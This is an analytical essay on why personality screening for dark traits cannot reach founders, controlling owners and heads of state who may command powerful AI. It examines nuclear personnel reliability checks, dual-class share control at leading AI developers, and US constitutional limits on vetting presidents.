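# Why personality screening cannot reach founders, controlling owners and heads of state

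## What a personality screen needs, and who falls outside it

A personality screen is an assessment of someone's lasting traits that can keep them out of a post or remove them from it. Employers, armed forces and security services already run roughly this kind of check on applicants. Since 2020, a few writers concerned with the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have proposed also screening heads of government, chief executives and the leaders of AI companies. They worry that a cruel or ruthless person in command of very capable AI could do more damage than the same person could with any earlier technology, and that the damage might be permanent.

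But people at the very top mostly did not apply to anyone for their positions. A founder starts a company. A controlling owner (a person or group with enough votes to elect a majority of a company's directors) buys or keeps the shares. A head of state (here, whoever holds a country's highest executive power, including a prime minister) wins office.

The relevant traits are psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad, or simply dark traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020) describe all four in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive for their own ends and care little whether it is right. Narcissists overrate their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with an absence of guilt, and sadists enjoy hurting others. Many people have these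 traits to a mild degree, so a screen would look for extreme cases. The traits tend to occur together and seem fairly stable over a lifetime. Screening depends on that stability, because otherwise a test at forty would be little help in predicting conduct at fifty. Althaus and Baumann suspect that people high in dark traits are overrepresented among business and political leaders, partly because such people often want power, but they call the evidence linking these leaders to broad long-term risks "fairly weak".

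### Five requirements and a missile officer

For a screen to keep anyone out of anything, five things have to be in place:

1. a gatekeeper (the person or body that can require an assessment and refuse the post on its result) who does not depend on the candidate;
2. some power to make the candidate cooperate, by sitting the interview, releasing the records or giving the sample;
3. a measure that the candidate cannot easily fake;
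4. power to refuse the post or take it away;
5. repeat checks, because people change and because some of them hide things well the first time.

An American missile officer, who serves on a crew that would launch land-based nuclear weapons, meets all five. The officer is subject to the personnel reliability programme, which runs continuing medical, psychological and behavioural checks on people who handle nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the general rules, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints them with Air Force additions. Missile crew hold "critical" posts, the stricter of two grades, and must be eligible for a Top Secret security clearance (permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation).

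The gatekeeper is a certifying official, normally the commander of the officer's unit. A reviewing official from a higher level of command must screen the certifying official before that person starts work. One person cannot do both jobs for the same unit.

To hold the post, an officer must agree to let commanders and designated medical staff examine medical, mental-health, police, employment and credit records, including those that concern life off duty. Officers must also take a drug test every calendar year and report their own and their colleagues' problems. Some command-and-control posts also require random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The gatekeeper has leverage because the officer wants a post that someone else has the power to grant.

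The programme handles faking fairly well because it does not rely on a questionnaire. Medical staff review the available health records. The certifying official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person, using the results of a background investigation. Afterwards, supervisors and peers keep reporting on the officer. A clever officer might fool some of these people, but is unlikely to fool all of them for years.

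The programme assesses reliability, however, and dark traits are only a marginal part of that. The Department of the Air Force lists personality disorders as a concern alongside debt, crime and patterns of dishonesty, and leaves the outcome to the certifying official's "overall common sense judgment". There is no score or cut-off for narcissism or sadism. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program*, a similar scheme for people with access to nuclear explosives and materials, comes slightly closer to screening for such traits, because its continuous evaluation explicitly looks for people whose judgement may be impaired by "mental/personality disorders". A calm, disciplined and manipulative officer with a clean record might well pass either one. The missile officer's case is good evidence that a large institution can run a screen for decades, but it gives little reason to think the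 screen catches the people Althaus and Baumann have in mind.

The certifying official can quickly suspend an officer from nuclear duties on their own authority, for an initial three months, renewable in three-month steps up to a year. If the problem persists, decertification follows. The officer receives written reasons within fifteen working days, the reviewing official examines the case, and the decision, if approved, goes on the permanent record. Commanders must also observe their people on a "frequent and consistent" basis. An officer who has been out of their sight for more than sixty days, on leave or deployment, goes through another records check and interview on return. Officers also complete a new security questionnaire every five years, with continuous vetting in between.

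Senior officers do face fewer checks. Commanders above the level of a wing (the main Air Force unit on a base) can certify others without being certified themselves, unless their own post requires it. But rank by itself exempts nobody. A general who takes on airborne launch duties needs certification at the critical level, and the Air Force's vice chief of staff is the certifying official for the officers who run its major commands. Generals can be screened because they have superiors who can run the screen. Someone with no superior can't be screened this way, and the president, who is outside the programme altogether, is the obvious example.

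### The argument in premises

Call a person in command whom no independent gatekeeper can screen an exempt leader. The argument that the people who command powerful AI will be exempt leaders goes like this:

1. Command of powerful AI will lie with founders, controlling owners and heads of state.
2. Nobody hires these people. They select themselves, or voters elect them.
3. They appoint or control whoever would have to examine them.
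4. A screen binds only where an independent gatekeeper can compel the examination and refuse the post.
5. So a screen reaches only the people below them.

Premise 1 is a forecast and could be wrong. A salaried chief executive with no block of votes might run the leading AI company, and the board that hired that person could have asked for an assessment first. The premise also matters less if leaders continue to need many willing human helpers, because screening the helpers would then still constrain the leader.

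Premise 2 is true of founders almost by definition. It is less accurate for elected leaders, because voters are a loose kind of gatekeeper. Voters can reject a candidate, but they can't order one to hand over medical records or sit for an interview, and once they have chosen, they usually have to wait years to choose again. A party that picks its candidates is closer to the missile officer's commander, at least until a candidate comes to dominate the party.

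The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, a founder who began as their own boss could still be screened later, once the company had directors who could dismiss them. Premise 3 holds much more strongly for some people than for others. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can replace directors who ask for an examination, but one who has sold down to a small stake cannot. Similarly, the premise holds more strongly for heads of state who choose the people who run the investigating agencies and the courts.

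When all the premises hold, three of the five requirements fail directly: the gatekeeper's independence, the power to compel cooperation and the power to refuse a candidate. Repeat checks also fail, because nobody can insist on a second one. Only the hard-to-fake measure is unaffected, and it is the only part psychologists could supply, so better tests alone do little about exempt leaders. A decent leader might gladly volunteer, but if candidates can call off the check at any time, the people examined will mostly be those with little to fear from it.

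"Cannot" is ambiguous here. It could mean that no law permits the screen, for instance because a constitution fixes who may stand for office and allows no further test. It could also mean that no one has the power to impose a screen, whatever the law allows, or that no one has a motive to impose one.

Suppose the directors of an AI company want a psychological report on its founder, and no law prevents it. If the founder holds most of the votes, the directors lack the power to act on the report, because the founder can remove them first. If the founder doesn't hold a majority, the directors have that power but may have no motive to use it, because they think the company is worth far more with the founder than without.

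A missing law, a lack of power and a lack of motive are separate obstacles, and different facts bear on each. If even one country lawfully examines its presidential candidates, the claim that no law could permit it is false, but whether any company's board would dare remains an open question. The remedies differ too. A legislature can write a missing law, and a bad enough scandal can change motives in a week, but a lack of power changes only when votes or offices change hands. Strictly, "cannot" refers to a lack of power. A lack of motive means "will not", though for anyone living under the leader, decades of "will not" have much the same effect.

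### Who has proposed screening leaders

Althaus and Baumann name heads of government and chief executives as the people to screen. Most of their proposal concerns the test itself, and they call for research into "manipulation-proof" measures of dark traits. They give four reasons why so few people have shown interest in adopting such tests. The tests would be difficult and perhaps expensive to develop. Ruthless people can be useful to a company or a party, for example in negotiations, so it may not want to screen them out. Most people overrate their own ability to spot bad character. Tests of any kind are also rare for elected and appointed office. The list does not include the lack of anyone with the power to make a leader take the test.

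Their main precedent is the security clearance. A top-secret clearance can involve interviews with former spouses, friends and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph, and people accept this because the stakes are high. That is a fair point about how much intrusion the public will tolerate. But with a clearance, as with the missile officer's certification, the state holds something the applicant wants. The comparison does not identify anyone who could take the state's role when the person being examined runs the state.

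Althaus and Baumann describe a second route that needs no gatekeeper. They write that many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but that voicing the suspicion was dangerous and others could dismiss it as slander. A test that everyone trusted, together with strong norms about using it on political leaders, would have made the suspicion common knowledge, meaning that each person would have known it and known that the others knew it. Colleagues, backers and voters could then have withdrawn their support without waiting for an official to act. Candidates would also have a reason to volunteer for the test, to show they could be trusted.

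This approach could work on someone still seeking power. It is much less effective on a leader who already controls the police or the votes, and it assumes that the public cares. Althaus and Baumann are unsure of that. They wonder why voters do not generally demand such tests, or tax returns, and raise the "frightening possibility" that some voters like their leaders moderately malevolent. They also warn that a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, which would ruin the trust that the approach depends on.

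They add that near-universal adoption is unnecessary, since a few companies or government departments would already make a difference. That seems right for ordinary senior posts. But for command of powerful AI, it matters a great deal which organizations adopt screening, and a founder with something to hide is the least likely to adopt it early.

Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (existential risks and risks of astronomical suffering), takes up the same idea and is more hopeful about uptake. Small improvements in measurement would persuade some organisations to adopt tests early, and others would follow their example. Harris suggests screening politicians and the staff of laboratories working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A test could set a hard cut-off or merely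 inform a decision, and organisations could use it at selection, before promotion or during reviews. A politician might be tested when the party decides whether to let them stand, when they are offered a ministry and in the run-up to re-election. Someone at a start-up would be tested at hiring, before promotion to the top executive ranks and during regular performance reviews.

On nearly every one of those occasions, somebody else makes a decision about the candidate's career. A founder goes through none of the three at their own start-up, and a prime minister is the one who offers ministries to others. Harris is most optimistic about the earliest stages, sensibly, because turning a candidate down is easier than firing one, but founders have no such stage. The plan suits the staff it names but applies less to the people who employ them.

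Commenters on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* raised the problem of who would impose a test. One expected such tests to work best in large organisations such as civil services, which control promotion, and was less hopeful about elections, "where there is not a system that can enforce the use of such measures". The same commenter noted that tests for psychopathy already exist and that organisations do not use them, which suggests strong barriers. A reply conceded the point about elections but called it conceivable that voters would one day demand such measures. As a precedent, it cited the roughly 1.7 million polygraph tests American companies gave in 1985, before a 1988 law stopped the practice. Those tested were employees and job applicants, so the precedent supports the commenter's view of where screening works at least as well as it supports the reply.

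Another commenter thought that even a perfectly accurate test would meet resistance, partly because people who know they are malevolent "might have enough power to hinder this". One of the authors replied by proposing a modest version, in which results would stay private and a bad one would bar a person only from highly influential positions, such as senator, member of Congress or chief executive of a leading AGI company. This would reassure ordinary people who fear for their jobs and reputations, but it would also limit the screen to the positions where a gatekeeper is hardest to find.

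In a later reply in the same thread, one commenter had become less keen on technical fixes and preferred investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers, neither of which needs the leader's consent. The commenter who had worried about powerful people blocking the test gave an example from their home country, the Czech Republic. People who handle secrets every day hold a security clearance, but as far as the commenter knew, the Czech president does not, and neither do people in many other posts who can pressure those with a clearance.

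## How founders and controlling owners choose who judges them

In an ordinary listed company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else, directly or through managers. Any step could include a personality screen, because at each one somebody can refuse a candidate the post. The directors could make an assessment a condition of the chief executive's job, and the board's nominating committee could ask the same of people it considers proposing as directors.

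Nobody in the company appoints the shareholders, who hold their position because they bought or kept the stock. That hardly matters while ownership is scattered, since no single shareholder has control. But once one person has most of the votes, the directors depend on that person for their seats. Even dismissing a controlling owner as chief executive would change little, because the owner would still pick the next board. A screen that could stop someone from gaining control would have to be run from outside the company, or earlier, while the founder still needed other people's consent.

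### How a small stake becomes a majority

By the time a large company lists its shares, its founder rarely owns half of it. Founders who keep control mostly do it with dual-class shares, where one class, usually held by the founders, carries more votes per share than the other, often ten to one.

Suppose a founder holds a share *s* of the company's stock, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder then has 10*s* votes for every 1 − *s* votes held by the others, so the founder's part of the total is

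10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*) = 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, the founder has 10*s*/(1 + 9*s*) of the votes. That is a majority whenever *s* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. By this formula, Mark Zuckerberg's 13.4% of Meta gives him about 61% of the votes. A founder with 5% would have 34%, and one with 30% would have 81%. The founder with 30% could sell more than two thirds of that holding and still keep a majority of the votes.

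Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If half of a company's stock carried no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares would need only 1/22 of all the stock, about 4.5%. Where all shares vote together on each board seat, a founder with 51% of the votes can fill every seat.

Share structures with more than one class of stock used to be fairly unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had one, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

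### What the exchange lets a controlling owner skip

Stock exchanges normally require some distance between a company's managers and the people who oversee them. They relax this for a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the rocket company sold shares to the public, lists what the Nasdaq exchange lets such a company do without:

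- a board on which most directors are independent;
- a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, with a written charter, to select or recommend candidates for the board;
- a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors, with a charter of its own;
- yearly evaluations of how those two committees perform.

The nominating committee matters most here because in an ordinary company it is the natural place to screen directors, and it often leads the search for a new chief executive. In a controlled company, the owner may sit on the committee or fill it with colleagues. The exchange presumably allows this because a majority owner could vote down the committee's candidates anyway, so requiring independence would have no practical effect. That reasoning seems right, but it means the exchange drops the requirement in exactly the companies where an independent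 opinion of the leader is hardest to get.

Even the full rules would solve only part of the problem. The exchange's test of independence mainly covers a director's ties to the company, such as a job there or large payments from it, but a personality screen requires directors who are independent of the person they examine. An old friend of the founder who has no business with the company might pass the test and still be a poor judge of the founder's character.

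### Five developers in late 2026

The table shows which body could demand an assessment of the chief executive at each of five American companies that build leading AI models, and who chooses that body's members.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Who could demand an assessment | Who chose that body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with 82.3% | The board, but it cannot dismiss Musk | Musk |
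| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | The board, for as long as Zuckerberg leaves it in place | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half between them | The board | Page and Brin, neither of whom is chief executive |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% through a single share | The board | A trust for four seats, the founders for three |
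| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, as far as electing directors goes | The board, or the foundation behind it | The foundation's own directors |

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, so SpaceX's charter now determines who controls a leading AI developer. According to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), the final prospectus of 12 June gives Musk 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if the banks that sold the shares took up their full option to buy more. SpaceX has since confirmed that they did, so Musk's share is 82.3%. Earlier reports, in The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) and Fortune (2026), gave him 79% of the votes and about 42% of the equity.

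Some of those votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. The board has granted him about 1.3 billion shares, with ten votes each, that become fully his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and meets a second condition. That condition is a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people for a billion of the shares, and data centres away from Earth that supply 100 terawatts of computing a year for the rest. Musk can vote all of these shares in the meantime. If the company's count of outstanding shares includes them, as the filing's wording suggests, they carry about a fifth of all the votes.

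Musk doesn't need 82% to control the board, because the ten-vote shares, called Class B, have a separate right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight. He holds about 91.6% of Class B. The right lasts as long as he has most of the votes in that class, however small a part of the company the class becomes, so the one-eleventh threshold doesn't bind him. All the shares vote together on the other three directors, and he has a majority there too.

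Directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, even at founder-led companies with dual-class shares, as Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk*. SpaceX's charter takes that power away from the board. Only a majority of the Class B shares, voting as a separate class, can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. A Reuters report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, describes his removal as in effect a vote by Musk on himself.

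If all seven of SpaceX's other directors wanted a psychological report on Musk, their chairman, obtained one and found it alarming, they could publish it or resign, but they could not act on it as a missile officer's commander could. The board looks fairly independent on paper, because SpaceX judges five of its eight directors to be independent under the exchange's rules, more than a controlled company needs. But one of the five also sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk runs, and another, like Musk, co-founded PayPal. Such ties are common among technology investors and are no evidence of bad judgement, but anyone who decides whether a person passes a screen should not have them to that person.

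Outside shareholders can do even less. A shareholder could try to put a proposal to the annual meeting asking the company to commission an assessment. Under the bylaws that SpaceX adopted for its listing, the proposer must have held at least $1 million worth of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months, and must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk has under 18%, so the proposer would have to canvass Musk. A shareholder would need 3% of all shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135, to sue on the company's behalf, claiming that the directors had neglected their duty by never looking into the matter. The shareholder would then have to show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers, and failing to order a personality test doesn't fall into any of these categories.

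Meta is an example of the more usual form of founder control. Its directors could lawfully ask Zuckerberg for an assessment and dismiss him as chief executive over the result. But he holds 61% of the votes, so he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him. Meta's board has slightly more power than SpaceX's. It could force a public fight, which SpaceX's charter rules out, and some founders might back down to avoid the headlines and possible resignations.

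Alphabet separates control from management. Page and Brin hold mostly ten-vote shares, and the company has also issued a large class of stock with no votes, so the two keep their majority with only a few percent of the company. Neither has been chief executive since 2019. The person who runs Google's AI work day to day therefore has superiors, who could ask for an assessment before appointing anyone. The forecast that founders will command AI looks weakest here. Still, Page and Brin can together replace the hired chief executive, and nobody can screen them. If they wanted to return to the job, no one could require them to take an assessment they hadn't chosen to take. But neither founder has a majority alone, so the two would have to agree.

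### A trust above the board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, divides control differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Ten-vote shares would not keep the founders in the majority if they donated their wealth as promised. *'Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth'* (Dina, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 2% of the company and that all seven have promised to give most of their wealth away. By the formula above, 14% of the stock in ten-vote shares would give the seven 62% of the votes, but donating four fifths of it would leave them with 2.8% of the stock and 22% of the votes. The Class F share's votes do not depend on how much other stock the founders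 own, and as Lichtenberg explains, the company cannot dilute them by issuing new stock.

Like the other founder-controlled companies, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. But the 50.1% does not control most of the board seats, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust fills four of the seven seats and the founders' votes decide the other three.

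The trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Four places are filled, by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust's original form, in which it chose one of five directors and was to choose a majority as time passed and the company raised money. It is a purpose trust, so the trustees must manage it for a stated aim and not for the benefit of particular people.

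If Anthropic's trustees cared about the character of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, they could elect four directors who shared that concern. Those four could outvote the other three, require an assessment and dismiss Amodei if it went badly. The founders could not use their general votes to remove them. Of the four founder-controlled companies in the table, only Anthropic has a board majority that the founders do not elect, so the premise that leaders appoint or control whoever would examine them is only partly true there.

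It's partly true because the founders still have some influence over the trust. Stokel-Walker notes that they took part in choosing the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so it still depends on judging character, now that of the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees, who have a limited class of voting stock. A founder would therefore have to win over the staff first, which Musk and Zuckerberg don't have to do. A popular founder might well manage that, and people high in narcissism or Machiavellianism can be very good at making themselves popular.

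Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That might be a serious weakness in decisions about dangerous models, but it seems closer to an advantage in judging a chief executive, because several trustees have spent their careers hiring, overseeing or advising people in high office.

Having seven founders share one vote is a modest safeguard. A single founder with extreme dark traits could not use the Class F share without persuading most of the others, and if the founders can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. This protection weakens as founders leave. The share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two founders who agreed could presumably direct it for a time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the share lapses.

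### A foundation that appoints everyone

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial business, and no founder controls it through shares. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation owns only 26% of the equity, but under an agreement with California's attorney general it appoints and removes every director of the business, as Stokel-Walker reports. On paper, the chief executive, Sam Altman, is therefore as easy to screen as any salaried manager. The foundation could tell the directors to require an assessment and replace any director who refused. An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

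A foundation has no shareholders, so its directors ordinarily choose their own successors. This protects them from a founder with a large block of stock, but a persuasive chief executive who has a say in each appointment can still fill the board with friends over time. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, however, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

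Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is rare in the industry. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone named in his place decides whether to release a model, with advice from an internal group.

The committee at OpenAI has most of what a screen needs, including an independent chair, the power to refuse approval and a reason to look again whenever something changes. But it reviews models, and its stated remit does not cover the person who signs off their release. The foundation already has authority over every director, so extending the reviews to people would not require a new layer of the company. The foundation could adopt a rule that this committee, or a similar one, reviews the chief executive's fitness every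 few years. The obstacle is therefore much more a lack of motive than a lack of power.

### Why founders say they should keep control

Founders who keep control say outside shareholders are impatient. A company that spends ten years on something unproven will have many bad quarters, and investors who can replace the board may not wait. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, report that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, grants that this arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns but notes that it concentrates authority in a small group.

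The argument is especially strong for AI. If a developer finds signs that a new model worth billions in revenue is dangerous, holding it back would lose that revenue immediately, while the benefit, an avoided accident, would never appear in the accounts. Many shareholders with small stakes might well vote to release the model, but a founder who cares about safety and can't be removed is free to refuse.

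Some evidence suggests that founder control is at least compatible with good business. Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites, cover technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Three years after listing, those with dual-class shares had outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class had lagged by 2.4. The gap probably overstates the effect of the share structure, because founders can demand extra votes mainly when investors are already desperate to buy. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, so they would not show whether a founder who made shareholders rich had exposed everyone else to great danger.

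A founder's voting control can stop investors from forcing a reckless release, but it also stops them from preventing one. Investment officials who protested against SpaceX's plans made a similar argument about financial risk. In Fortune's summary, the shareholders carry most of the economic risk and have no voice. With powerful AI, people who own no shares carry much of the risk too. The case for founder control also assumes that the founder cares about the mission and will continue to. A personality screen would be one way to check that, but control allows the founder to decline it, and the company's charter protects that control whether the founder is conscientious or sadistic.

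Founder control mostly removes shareholders' check on performance, which catches bad character only when it starts to hurt the share price. Shareholders are not an obvious guard against bad character, since they might happily back a manipulative chief executive who made them money.

A company's leaders can also be insulated from investors without being insulated from everyone. Anthropic gives roughly this reasoning for its trust. The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation balance the public's interest against profit, but makes them accountable only to shareholders for how they do it, and the trust is an attempt to make them accountable to someone else too. SpaceX's charter protects its founder from both investors and directors, but the argument about impatient shareholders supports only the protection from investors. A founder who wanted only time to pursue a long-term mission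 could accept a body like the trust, with no stake in next quarter's profits, and let it choose most of the board.

The opportunity to insist on such a body tends to come before control is complete. According to Dina, Anthropic had to ask its existing shareholders in the autumn of 2026 to approve the new class of stock that gives its founders 50.1% of the votes. Those shareholders could in principle have made their consent conditional, for example on an assessment of the people who would hold the stock. Once the stock exists, its holders have a majority of the votes on any later proposal of that kind.

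## Why vetting stops below a head of state

An American president has a legal protection from screening that founders lack, because the Constitution sets the conditions for holding the office and probably allows no others. The United States vets people for sensitive work, and about 4.2 million held security clearances in October 2019, but the president does not need a clearance.

### An order the president can rewrite

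Most of the rules for clearances come from *Executive Order 12968*, which President Bill Clinton issued in 1995 and later presidents have kept and amended. An agency may normally show an employee classified information only after investigators have found positive signs of honesty, strength of character and sound judgement, among other qualities. Any doubt counts against the employee, and the agency investigates again from time to time. Much of what investigators learn would be useful to know about a head of state, but the order defines an employee as "a person, other than the President and Vice President", who works for an agency.

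Under the same order, no employee qualifies for access through a title or rank. A president, however, gets access by holding the office. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains that by tradition the government treats anyone who holds a post prescribed by the Constitution as trustworthy, including the vice president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. Agencies can still refuse a member of Congress information that the member's work doesn't require, but they can't refuse a president on those grounds.

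The Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows government secrecy, points out that the president can also change the order at will. A president could therefore remove the exemption and volunteer for an investigation. But the investigators and the official who decided the result would all work for the president, who could restore the exemption at any time.

Even a compulsory clearance would detect dark traits only crudely, much as the missile officers' programme does. Officials decide on clearances using thirteen guidelines, most of which cover matters such as foreign ties, debt, drugs and crime. One covers psychological conditions and another personal conduct, so a record of lying would count.

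### What Congress could try

Congress could try to replace the president's rules with a law. In 1994 it told the president to set up clearance procedures under which people generally need a background check before they see secrets, but it exempted the president and vice president. A new law could drop the exemption and either withhold secrets from an uncleared president or bar that person from office.

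A law withholding secrets from the president would conflict with what the Supreme Court wrote in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that refitted nuclear-armed submarines, because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose all of it and a past drinking problem. He lost his job, and the court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the refusal. In passing, the court traced the president's control over national security information mainly to the role of commander in chief, and added that this power "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". If that is right, Congress would be trying to keep information from the person the Constitution puts in charge of it.

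It is debatable how much of this the court decided. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions on *Egan* and concluded that people often misread it (described in Federation of American Scientists, 2009). The court had to decide whether Congress had meant the board to review clearances, and Fisher thinks the passages on presidential power strayed from that question and caused confusion. The justices also wrote that courts hold back in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which seems to leave Congress some room.

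Presidents have resisted attempts by Congress to limit their control of classified information. George W. Bush in 2004 and Donald Trump in 2017 each signed a bill while objecting to parts of it that touched that control, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Who Gets Access?* (2019). *Who Gets Access?* argues that if Congress tried to dictate clearances for the president's closest advisers, the president would hold "the best cards". Congress would presumably fare worse in a fight over the president's own access. The officials who would have to withhold the secrets also work for the president, who can replace most of the senior ones.

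The other kind of law would make a clearance or a personality screen a condition of office. The Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, to be at least 35 years old and to have lived in the country for 14 years. The Congressional Research Service, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), says that adding a requirement such as a clearance would take a constitutional amendment.

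Adam Clayton Powell Jr. won re-election to the House of Representatives from New York in 1966. The House refused to seat him after a House committee found that he had diverted public money to himself and others and filed false expense reports. The Supreme Court ruled that the House had no right to exclude him, because he met the constitutional requirements of age, citizenship and residence, and the House could judge only whether he met those requirements.

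In *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the states. Arkansas voters had amended their state constitution to keep long-serving members of Congress off the ballot. Those members could still run as write-in candidates, so Arkansas argued that the measure only regulated the ballot and disqualified nobody. The court struck it down by five votes to four, holding that a state can't avoid the Constitution's list of qualifications by handicapping the people it would like to disqualify.

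Both cases concern Congress, whose qualifications are in a different article of the Constitution from the president's, so applying them to the presidency is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The majority in *Thornton* quoted the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story, who wrote that states have "just as much right, and no more" to add qualifications for a representative as for a president. The dissent also offers little support for a federal screening law. As the majority described it, the dissenters' rule was that if the Constitution does not address a power, the states have it and the federal government does not, which would perhaps let Arkansas screen candidates but not Congress.

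California tested the inference in 2019 with a law that kept presidential candidates off its primary ballots unless they published five years of tax returns. In *Griffin v. Padilla* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law while the case went on. The judge read *Thornton* as covering presidential candidates and thought the law probably added a qualification. A personality screen with a cut-off would be easier to challenge in court, because California only required candidates to publish their returns, whatever they showed. Jerry Brown, the previous governor, had vetoed an earlier version of the bill partly because he wondered whether states would next demand things like five years of health records.

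California's highest court then struck the law down under the state's own constitution. *Releasing the 1040, Not So EZ* notes that this left the larger constitutional questions undecided. No Supreme Court ruling therefore settles whether Congress or a state may require a presidential candidate to pass a test, but such a law would probably be struck down.

An amendment would avoid the problem, but it normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Many of the senators voting on it would hope to run for president themselves.

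### Major Hering's question

The gap is widest in the command of nuclear weapons. The Air Force puts its missile officers through the personnel reliability programme, but the president, who gives the launch order, is outside it. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, only the president could authorise the launch of a Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, during the Cold War. The president still holds that authority. Dick Cheney said on television while he was vice president that the president "doesn't have to check with anybody" before using it.

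In 1973 an Air Force major named Harold Hering was training to join a missile crew. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some check prevented one person from ordering a launch on a whim.

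Crews use codes to verify that a launch order comes from the president or a lawful successor, but the codes carry no information about that person's state of mind.

The Air Force removed Hering from the class. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he told a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to know whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force answered that this went beyond his "need to know". He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board rejected his appeal and recommended his discharge, and he left the service after about two years of appeals. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a Salvation Army counsellor, and volunteered on a suicide hotline. Decades later he said he had felt shame about the affair but still thought he had acted properly and would ask the question again.

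The Air Force had good reasons for not asking missile crews to judge the president's mental health. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that the crews will fire, and that belief is less certain if a crew might stop to consider the question. A junior officer underground, with minutes to decide, is also badly placed to judge. But these reasons don't explain why nobody else should do it earlier, when there is more time.

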